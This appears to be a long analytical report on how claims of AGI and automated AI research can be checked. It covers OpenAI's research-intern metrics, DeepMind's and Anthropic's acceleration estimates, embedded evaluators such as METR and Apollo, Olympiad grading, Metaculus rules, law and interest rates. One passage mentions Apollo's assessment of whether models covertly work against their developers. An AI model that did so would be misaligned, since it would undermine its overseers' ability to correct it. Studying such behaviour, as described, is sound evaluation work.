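The milestone matters because AI that does AI research is a step towards recursive self-improvement. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison called this OpenAI's "new AGI" (Willison, 2026). He seems to have been only half joking, since both terms are vague. But OpenAI published much more evidence for the intern than companies usually offer for AGI, some of which counts against a generous reading of the claim.

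### How the wording changed

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced two targets on a livestream on 28 October 2025. Altman's post the next day, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), gave the targets as an automated research intern by September 2026, running on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips used for AI), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". On the livestream he had called the September date only "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

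Early accounts of the target left its meaning open. The Information described AI that could do research at the level of a research intern. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, a less authoritative summary of the livestream, described the intern as a system that significantly accelerates researchers' work. These are different tests, because a tool that only fixed broken software could save researchers a great deal of time without doing anything like an intern's job.

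Pachocki was more specific in March 2026, when he spoke to MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). The news site Hvylya quotes him describing the intern as a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days".

| Date | Research intern | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | A "true automated AI researcher" that delivers research projects autonomously |
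| March 2026 | Takes on delegated tasks that would occupy a person for a few days | Many agents that independently tackle complex problems |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision |

The deadline and the length of the tasks stayed the same. "A skilled researcher" is, if anything, a stricter standard than "a person", because a skilled researcher gets more done in a few days. "Under human direction" is new but changes little, since a person already chooses which tasks to delegate, and human interns have supervisors too. Journalists called the intern "autonomous" in March, which may reflect what OpenAI told them, but Altman called it "automated" in October.

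"Well-defined" is a more important addition. Much of the difficulty in research is working out what to ask and what would count as an answer. An intern who has to find out why a new model is bad at arithmetic has a much harder job than one who has to run 12 listed experiments and plot the results. The September definition requires only the second kind of work. It also requires that some of the tasks take a few days, but doesn't specify how many or how often the system must succeed at them.

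So the target narrowed somewhat between March and September. But OpenAI had never published a clear threshold, so critics can't fairly accuse it of swapping one for an easier one. Apart from the dates, the only number in Altman's October summary was the quantity of chips, and OpenAI did not say in September how many the intern used.

It did not name the system either. Its evidence covers coding agents that ran on a series of models between January and August. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments, so readers can't tell how much of the mid-August work Astra did.

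### What an agent-workday measures

OpenAI's most widely quoted figure is that, by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the figure means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, as Jungco explains. Before June, the organisation's agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

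One agent running 24 hours a day scores 3, whatever it produces, so a score of 3.1 does not show that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues. A research group of 100 people would reach 3.1 with about 103 agents running nonstop, or with 74 if the count includes weekends, when most of the people are at home.

| What the agents do | Agent-workdays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent repeats a failing command for 24 hours | 3 | Nothing |
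| Eight agents work on the same bug for eight hours, and one fixes it | 8 | One bug fixed |
| One agent fixes the bug in an hour | 0.125 | One bug fixed |

The best agent in the table has the lowest score. If OpenAI released a model that did the same work in half the time, and researchers gave it no extra work, the figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.55. Running time can also understate what agents contribute, because an agent may write in an hour what would take a person all day. The figure shows little more than that OpenAI's researchers run agents a lot. Mink makes the same distinction between how long agents run and how much useful research they do in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*.

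The investor Tunguz tried to convert the figure into useful work. He counted the 16 hours after a person goes home as two extra shifts, then halved them to about one because OpenAI reported that people had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks. But OpenAI's report was about tasks that succeeded with some help, so they were not lost work, and the calculation leaves out the tasks that failed.

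In an exploratory analysis of the time that coding agents save, the evaluation group METR (2026) excluded failed tasks, abandoned work, time spent setting up and managing agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that an experienced engineer would not have introduced. Readers would learn much more from an analysis of OpenAI's agents under those rules than from the agents' total running time.

Spending has similar problems. When OpenAI ranked its researchers by their use of agents, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. The researchers presumably run so many agents because they find them useful, but spending also rises when a model is expensive or needs several attempts.

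### Experiments, successes and interventions

OpenAI also reported that its researchers were writing code faster and that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since it began tracking the number in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company acknowledged that it also had far more computing power than in 2025. More computing power could let researchers run more experiments even without help from AI.

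The success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across the groups, so the improvement does not come only from researchers choosing shorter tasks. The researchers may still have learned which tasks of a given length suit an agent.

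OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly change the success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 long tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 10 clearly fail and 50 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 80%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended research than in fixing software, because you can check whether a program runs. The grouping by length is also approximate. METR found that even people who know the full context struggle to estimate how long a task would take.

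Over the last six months of the data, people still stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-word approval or a complete change of method, so the count does not show how much of the work the agent did. The definition allows for human direction, and an intern who needed a few corrections would still meet it.

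The bigger gap is in task length. Four to eight hours is at most one working day, while the definition mentions tasks of a few days. OpenAI's commentary on its results does not give a success rate for tasks that long, and results for shorter tasks may not carry over. If an AI completed half of all six-hour tasks without help, and needed help at a steady rate, it would complete only about 6% of 24-hour tasks (three working days) without help (0.5⁴). Real tasks will not follow this rule exactly, but it shows why success on a one-day task is weak evidence about a three-day one.

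Two other pieces of evidence are more convincing than the running time. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has received those requests instead. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Leaving agents running overnight could not produce these declines. They suggest that agents have taken over some work that people used to do for one another, but troubleshooting is only one part of an intern's job.

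OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every kind of activity grew between January and August, including writing code, giving technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. This is consistent with a capable assistant working on well-defined tasks. It gives little support for calling the agents "interns" if the word means junior scientists with ideas of their own.

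### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and did not claim that research was going 3.1 times faster. It wrote that the overall pace of progress probably would not keep up with its figures, because research has many bottlenecks, and that the work hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' time. It also acknowledged that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to train or release a system.

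The concession about bottlenecks follows from simple arithmetic. If agents made half of a researcher's work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the researcher would finish only twice as fast. If agents instead did that half three times as fast, the whole job would take two thirds of the time (½ + ⅙), so the researcher would finish 1.5 times as fast.

Public evidence also shows that capable agents do not automatically speed up a field. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable overall acceleration in improvements to algorithms by August. The data included two long-running contests to train small AI models faster, in which language models had helped set some of the records. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could cheaply improve on the best known results for five optimisation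 problems, and METR would have expected this technology to speed up progress overall. Progress inside OpenAI could be faster than these public contests suggest, but the finding is a good reason to ask for evidence that research has improved, as well as evidence that agents are doing more work.

The methods appendix is less helpful than the list of concessions. Its general notes define a "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and warn that the figures miss some use of agents. They don't say how OpenAI counted running time or how often its classifier was right, so an outsider could not use them to repeat the measurements.

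Even so, OpenAI deserves credit for naming a date in public, admitting that it might fail, and then reporting on the target under its original name. It also published some of its methods, along with results that weaken its claim, such as the frequency of interventions. Altman's forecast of an internal system he would call AGI has come with nothing comparable. The evidence supports the modest version of OpenAI's claim, that agents now do a good deal of well-defined technical work for its researchers under supervision, but does not yet establish that they can reliably complete multi-day tasks.

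### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its own research speed within about two months. In October 2026, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reported that AI was automating some components of the research while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

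On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. He also credited it with strengthening the lab's position among its competitors, according to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

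Both statements can be true. In the interview, "recursive self-improvement" seems to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is much less than AI speeding up the whole process. AI's help could also be important without making progress faster. If research would otherwise have slowed by 20% because the easy ideas had run out, and AI made up the difference, the index would still rise in a straight line. The pace may also have changed between the report and the interview.

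The difference in emphasis also fits the two settings, because rapid acceleration is a reason for more precautions in a safety report and a selling point in an interview. Anthropic may have been slow to recognise a similar milestone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its own early-warning threshold in July.

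Kavukcuoglu did not quantify "major". To reconcile the accounts, Google would have to publish its index up to November and estimate how fast it would have risen without AI's help, which is possible but imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an outside assessment by METR that put Anthropic's pace of progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. That result can't be applied to Google or OpenAI, but unlike a count of agent-workdays, it measures progress.

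### Evidence that would confirm the intern claim

The claim is plausible. In July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, over a human research intern for most tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

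Brown's remark suggests a better test than anything in OpenAI's announcement, which has no human baseline. Researchers could collect, say, 100 well-defined tasks that no agent has tried and that would each take a skilled person two to four days. They would randomly assign half to a named AI system and half to human interns, with the same instructions and computer access. Experts would judge the results without knowing whether the AI or an intern had produced them. OpenAI would report every outcome, including the uncertain ones, and count the minutes that people spent helping.

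Those minutes matter because an intern's value depends on the time it saves. Suppose a task would take a researcher 24 hours. With an agent, the researcher spends two hours writing instructions, one hour making corrections and three hours checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher has to start again alone.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up on the task |
|---|---|---|
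| 0% | 6 + 24 = 30 hours | 0.8 times |
| 60% | 6 + 0.4 × 24 = 15.6 hours | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 6 + 0.1 × 24 = 8.4 hours | 2.9 times |

If the agent runs for two days without a break, it scores 6 agent-workdays in all three rows, including the one where it wastes the researcher's time.

The research group Epoch AI has run a small outside test of this kind. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's verdict on whether the models could automate it was "not yet". This does not refute OpenAI, because Epoch does not train frontier models and replacing a research group is a much higher bar than assisting one. But OpenAI could build a similar test from the work done in its own laboratory.

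### A checkable target for March 2028

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has not published a threshold for meeting that target, and its description of the system has already become softer. In October 2025 Pachocki described a system "autonomously delivering" research projects, according to ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, and Altman called it a "true" automated researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI described one that "can work under human supervision", which could mean anything from a monthly review to hourly corrections.

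Pachocki also warned in 2025 that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The warning is sensible, since a machine may do research quite differently. It also makes a written definition more necessary, because the ordinary meaning of "researcher" won't settle whether the system meets the target.

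A checkable definition might require one named system to complete at least 12 of 20 research projects by 31 March 2028. Outside researchers would choose unanswered questions that they expect would each take an experienced AI researcher three months. The system would get the question and a fixed computing budget, and people could spend no more than one working day helping with each project. A project would count as complete if independent experts could reproduce the result and judged it as good as an experienced researcher's work.

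These numbers are only an example, but they show how often the test would give the wrong answer. If the projects are independent, a system that completes 40% of such projects in the long run would pass by luck about 6% of the time, and one that completes 80% would pass about 99% of the time. A system that completes exactly 60% would pass only about 60% of the time, so after a narrow pass or failure, the test would need more projects.

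The definition would also have to separate help from safety monitoring. Telling the system which experiment to run next should count against its independence, but stopping a dangerous experiment should not, since OpenAI has good reason to keep people watching a system that can improve AI. Both are forms of "human supervision", so a company that recorded them together could describe almost any amount of help as supervision.

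OpenAI should publish the definition and name the judge well before the test, and it should date and explain any later change. It should also state what would count as a miss. For example, a system that completes 11 projects by the deadline, or 12 by June 2028, would miss the target, though either result would be a remarkable achievement.

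## Who can check the claim from outside

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had performed at gold-medal level in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Analytics India Magazine reports that each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind had the contest's own coordinators grade its answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its answers.

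The value of an outside verdict depends on how much the certifier can see, whether they are independent of the company, whether the criteria were fixed before the result, and whether the certifier may publish what they find. OpenAI, for example, chose its own outside graders.

### Two gold-medal claims at the Olympiad

OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, according to the researcher Alexander Wei, whose announcement Willison reproduces. It had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The three medallists graded each proof independently and all had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the coordinators had graded its model by the same criteria they used for the students.

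BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* reports that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued OpenAI could not claim a gold-medal level without the organisers' grading guideline. The guideline mattered because OpenAI's graders had given it 35 points, exactly the minimum for a gold medal that year. If slightly stricter official graders had taken off one point, the result would have been silver.

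However, both companies published their proofs, so any competent mathematician could grade them again. Luong's complaint was about the medal, not the mathematics. OpenAI's use of a hand-picked panel did much less harm than it would have if the company had published only the score.

The companies also disagreed about timing. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the party. Google DeepMind waited until Monday. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO's board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that a board member the company spoke to beforehand had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. Both men may have been describing real requests.

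Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered the IMO. Brown told TechCrunch that the IMO had approached OpenAI months earlier about a formal mathematics competition. OpenAI declined because it was working on systems that use ordinary language, and it did not know about the IMO's arrangement with Google. OpenAI graded its own results and got its headlines two days before Google. Companies often don't wait for a certifier, perhaps because they would lose publicity.

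Even the official grade covered only part of Google's claim. The IMO's coordinators certified the proofs and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score, but he said the organisers could not verify how much computing power an AI had used or whether people had helped it. The public had to rely on Google's account of those conditions.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Most claims about AGI do not include a result that outsiders can check for themselves. If the system is unreleased, or the claim is about how a company works, the certifier needs access to the company.

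On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluation group. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

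METR is fairly independent. It says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic, finding in a May review that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is weaker in this respect because Anthropic is paying the firm to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator with that much business at stake has a reason to stay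 on good terms with its client. Anthropic also acknowledges in that document that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

A company's power to redact an outside assessment can matter more than its lack of a veto over the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, put Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to a notice at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but readers could not examine that material. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up.

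METR had avoided this earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined four companies and could state that, apart from exceptions it marked, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November study dealt with how Anthropic makes progress. That information is much more valuable to a competitor, as would be most evidence that a company had reached AGI first.

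The November study still revealed something that Anthropic had not made public. In August the company had reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which METR was able to read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

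Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it reported only that the estimate was below two, when the estimate was almost two. Readers know how close it was only because an outsider had seen both versions. Anthropic also had an interest in an estimate below two if a higher one would have called for more precautions.

Brinsa also reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This speedup is different from the rate at which models improve, but a company could easily have put it in a headline. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

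METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself or independently rerun Anthropic's tests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

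| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, without pay; no published results on internal-only models |
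| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

The access is much narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

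OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is useful because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least lower their confidence.

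OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before they are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but when the finding is that a claim about a model's abilities is exaggerated, a delay would mainly let the claim circulate uncorrected for longer.

The four assessors are examining alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and none has the job of deciding whether a model is AGI. If Altman announced on 31 December that OpenAI had an internal system he would call AGI, Transluce could not publish its results on that system even if it had tested it, and Apollo would be looking for subversion, not measuring general ability. The fact that OpenAI has independent assessors would therefore not support the announcement.

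*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI and Transluce's six-week pilot falls well short of that, though they intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### Forecasting questions with written rules

Forecasting sites have had to define AGI precisely because someone eventually has to score the forecasts. On Metaculus, where people publish probabilities and earn points for accuracy, each question has written resolution rules, which state what would count as the event. The site has two well-known questions on when the first general AI will arrive. Each requires one system to pass four tests:

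| Kind of test | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
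| Acting in a world | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

Both questions also require a unified system, so a company can't meet the criteria by combining four specialised programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on the exam or describe what it is doing in the game.

These rules are much better than an executive's opinion. Metaculus published them years before the systems of 2026 existed, no AI company wrote them, and anyone can check a new model against them.

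A company could nevertheless follow the rules but defeat their purpose. The exam and programming questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them and also spend months training a robot on that particular model car. The finished system might pass all four tests but be hopeless at assembling a bookcase or doing an office job.

A capable system could also fail either question's criteria. The weaker question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A language model that has read much of the internet has probably seen more, so it could fail this rule however good it is at mathematics. The stronger question relies on exam questions whose official answers are sometimes wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled. If even 30% of the official answers in a subject were wrong, a system that answered every question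 correctly would score 70% and miss the 75% threshold.

The Metaculus question's rules also allow the developer to supply evidence. They accept a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, or the verdict of a small committee of the question's author and two AI experts. Under the second option, a company could provide the evidence for its own milestone, though someone else would have to find it credible. Forecasters therefore have to predict how people will apply the rules as well as what AI will do. A Metaculus forecast that AGI will arrive in a given year is a forecast that this question will resolve then, which may not be when AGI arrives.

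### What the law can reach

In February 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court and sought a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI. He argued that the model therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, which covered only pre-AGI technology. As evidence, he cited GPT-4's exam results and a report by Microsoft researchers that the model showed "sparks" of AGI. But those researchers had called GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of AGI, which is a weaker claim than Musk needed to prove.

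OpenAI would normally gain from praise of its model, but in this case it had to argue that GPT-4 was not that good. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that GPT-4 was not AGI.

Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024, the day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August. The trial in the spring of 2026 was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. No court appears to have ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. A judge could have interpreted "AGI" as the contract used it, but that ruling would have settled Microsoft's rights, not what everyone else should mean by the term.

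Regulators have had more success with narrower claims. DoNotPay, an American company, in effect claimed human-level AI in one profession when it advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In 2024, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

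Investors have similar protection. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to pick investments. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They alleged that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

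These cases were manageable because an investigator could establish what the software did. The claim "AGI has arrived" is much harder to challenge. American courts generally treat vague praise as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled on Pizza Hut's challenge to the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a misleading statement of fact when Papa John's used it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected customers' decisions.

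By the same reasoning, a company that announced AGI next to a table of scores might give the word a more definite meaning than it has alone. The scores can be checked, and nobody would call it puffery if a company reported 99.9% on a benchmark after scoring 60%.

Brockman's "I do think we're there" is an opinion, which the law treats differently from a statement of fact but can still find misleading. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about the documents companies file when they sell shares, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be misleading in three ways: the speaker doesn't actually hold it, it contains a false statement of fact, or it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. So a company might still be liable if an executive told share buyers "we believe this is AGI" after the company's own tests had found that it was not.

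Huang's September post expressed the opinion that AGI had arrived and made a factual claim that someone could check, that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The chip figure was the part he corrected.

A forecast such as Altman's is even harder to challenge in court, because a wrong forecast is not in itself fraud. A plaintiff would usually have to show that the speaker didn't believe the forecast or knew of facts that undermined it. Legal cases also take years and generally require a plaintiff who lost money.

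More companies now use AGI-related language in documents with legal weight. The Motley Fool found that 21 of the 29 companies with such language in their US securities filings began using it after June 2025. Including a term in a filing doesn't make it easier to check. Meta's 2026 annual report, for example, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, which leaves open whose intelligence it must surpass and at which tasks.

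### What real interest rates would show

The economist Basil Halperin proposes using real interest rates as a check that no company controls. He argues that these rates would rise if investors expected AGI to make the economy grow much faster. Roytburg writes that the usual measure of real interest rates is the yield on inflation-protected US government bonds.

The argument starts with savers. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more. Businesses meanwhile want to borrow more, because new investments look profitable. Both effects push rates up. In a standard economic model, the relation is:

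real interest rate = impatience + (growth × a number for how quickly extra money loses its value to people)

Halperin's rule of thumb assumes that last number is 1, so each extra percentage point of expected growth adds one point to the real interest rate. In a 2023 essay, he, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish added that expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise rates, because people would have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Higher rates could therefore reflect either hopes or fears about AI.

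Investors have a lot of money at stake in whether the claim is true. Suppose a bond pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in ten years. At a real interest rate of 2% it is worth about $82 today, but at 10% it is worth about $39. Anyone confident that rates were about to rise that far could make a lot of money by betting against such bonds, and those bets would push the rate up.

The same calculation makes share prices a poor signal. Higher rates reduce the present value of future profits, so the arrival of AGI could in theory make Nvidia's shares fall even if its business improved.

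Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have talked of annual growth of 5%, 10% or more. Halperin says that if markets believed this, interest rates would be near 10%, which they are not. But his rule gives that result only for 10% growth. If growth rose from 2% to 5%, the rule would add three points to real rates, which Roytburg reports have risen by three to four points since 2021. A rise of that size would fit a belief in 5% growth.

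The timing fits much less well. Ten-year real rates rose by more than two percentage points in 2022, when the US central bank was fighting inflation, and nearly all of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Rates had also started from an unusually low level during the pandemic. So the increase is weak evidence that investors expect AGI, and it illustrates the main objection to the test, which is that interest rates move for many other reasons. For example, government borrowing raises them, and so does borrowing to build data centres, even if the data centres never produce AGI.

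A modest expectation of AGI would also be hard to detect in interest rates. If investors gave it a 25% chance of adding eight percentage points to growth, but only in the second half of the next ten years, the ten-year rate would rise by roughly 0.25 × 8 × 0.5, or one percentage point. Other causes could easily hide a change of that size. The test is therefore much better at ruling out that investors are nearly certain of an imminent boom than that they see a one-in-four chance of a later one.

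AI could also lower real rates, for example if workers who expect to lose their jobs save more. Halperin told Roytburg that investors worried about catastrophe or cyberattacks might sell shares and buy government bonds and gold, and that if they bought inflation-protected bonds, real rates would fall. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption also applies, since a system could meet a definition of AGI decades before it had much effect on growth.

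Finally, investors know only what is public or what they have paid to find out, and they may be wrong. Real interest rates can show whether investors are behaving as if AGI will soon transform the economy, but not whether a particular model has met a particular definition.

### Matching the certifier to the claim

| Certifier | Access | Independence | Criteria fixed in advance | Power to publish |
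|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad coordinators | The answers | High | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's hired medallists | The answers | Low, as OpenAI chose them | The contest's scale, without its official guideline | Through OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff | Fairly high | None for AGI | Yes, but Anthropic can redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests | Unpaid, but OpenAI approves the staff | None for AGI | Released models only, with possible redactions |
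| Metaculus | Public evidence | High | Yes | Yes |
| Courts and regulators | Can demand documents | High | Legal standards, none for AGI | Mostly |
| The bond market | Public information | High | None | Prices are public |

No certifier in the table is strong in every column. Those with the most access have given up some control over what they publish, while those free to publish mostly have the same access as the public. The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned might have combined access with independence, but it would still have needed criteria for judging the claim.

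Experts can check a proof or a piece of software without deep access, so the company should publish the work. For a benchmark score, the best certifier is whoever keeps the held-out tasks and runs the test, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with Astra. A company's claim about an unreleased system, or about how much its own research has sped up, needs an embedded evaluator with the right to publish results on that system and to disclose what the company removed.

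Forecasting rules work for predictions with a date, provided that someone other than the developer decides whether the event has happened. Regulators and courts are the right bodies to judge a specific false statement that a customer or investor relied on. Interest rates and ordinary statistics on growth and productivity are useful for checking claims that AGI is about to transform the economy.

Altman's year-end forecast falls between these categories because it has a date but concerns an internal system. Checking it would require a written definition, published before the system's results were known, and an evaluator who was given access to the system, asked to apply that definition and allowed to publish the verdict. OpenAI had announced no such arrangement by 5 December 2026.

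## Judging one claim from start to finish: GPT-6 Astra as AGI

The plainest version of the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 6 September 2026. The seven checks give these results:

1. Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post congratulating OpenAI on Astra. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered only a personal belief, and OpenAI has made no formal declaration.
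2. Huang had a lot to gain. Besides selling OpenAI its chips, Nvidia invested $30 billion in the company in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).
3. Neither man gave a threshold, so whoever judges the claim has to supply a definition.
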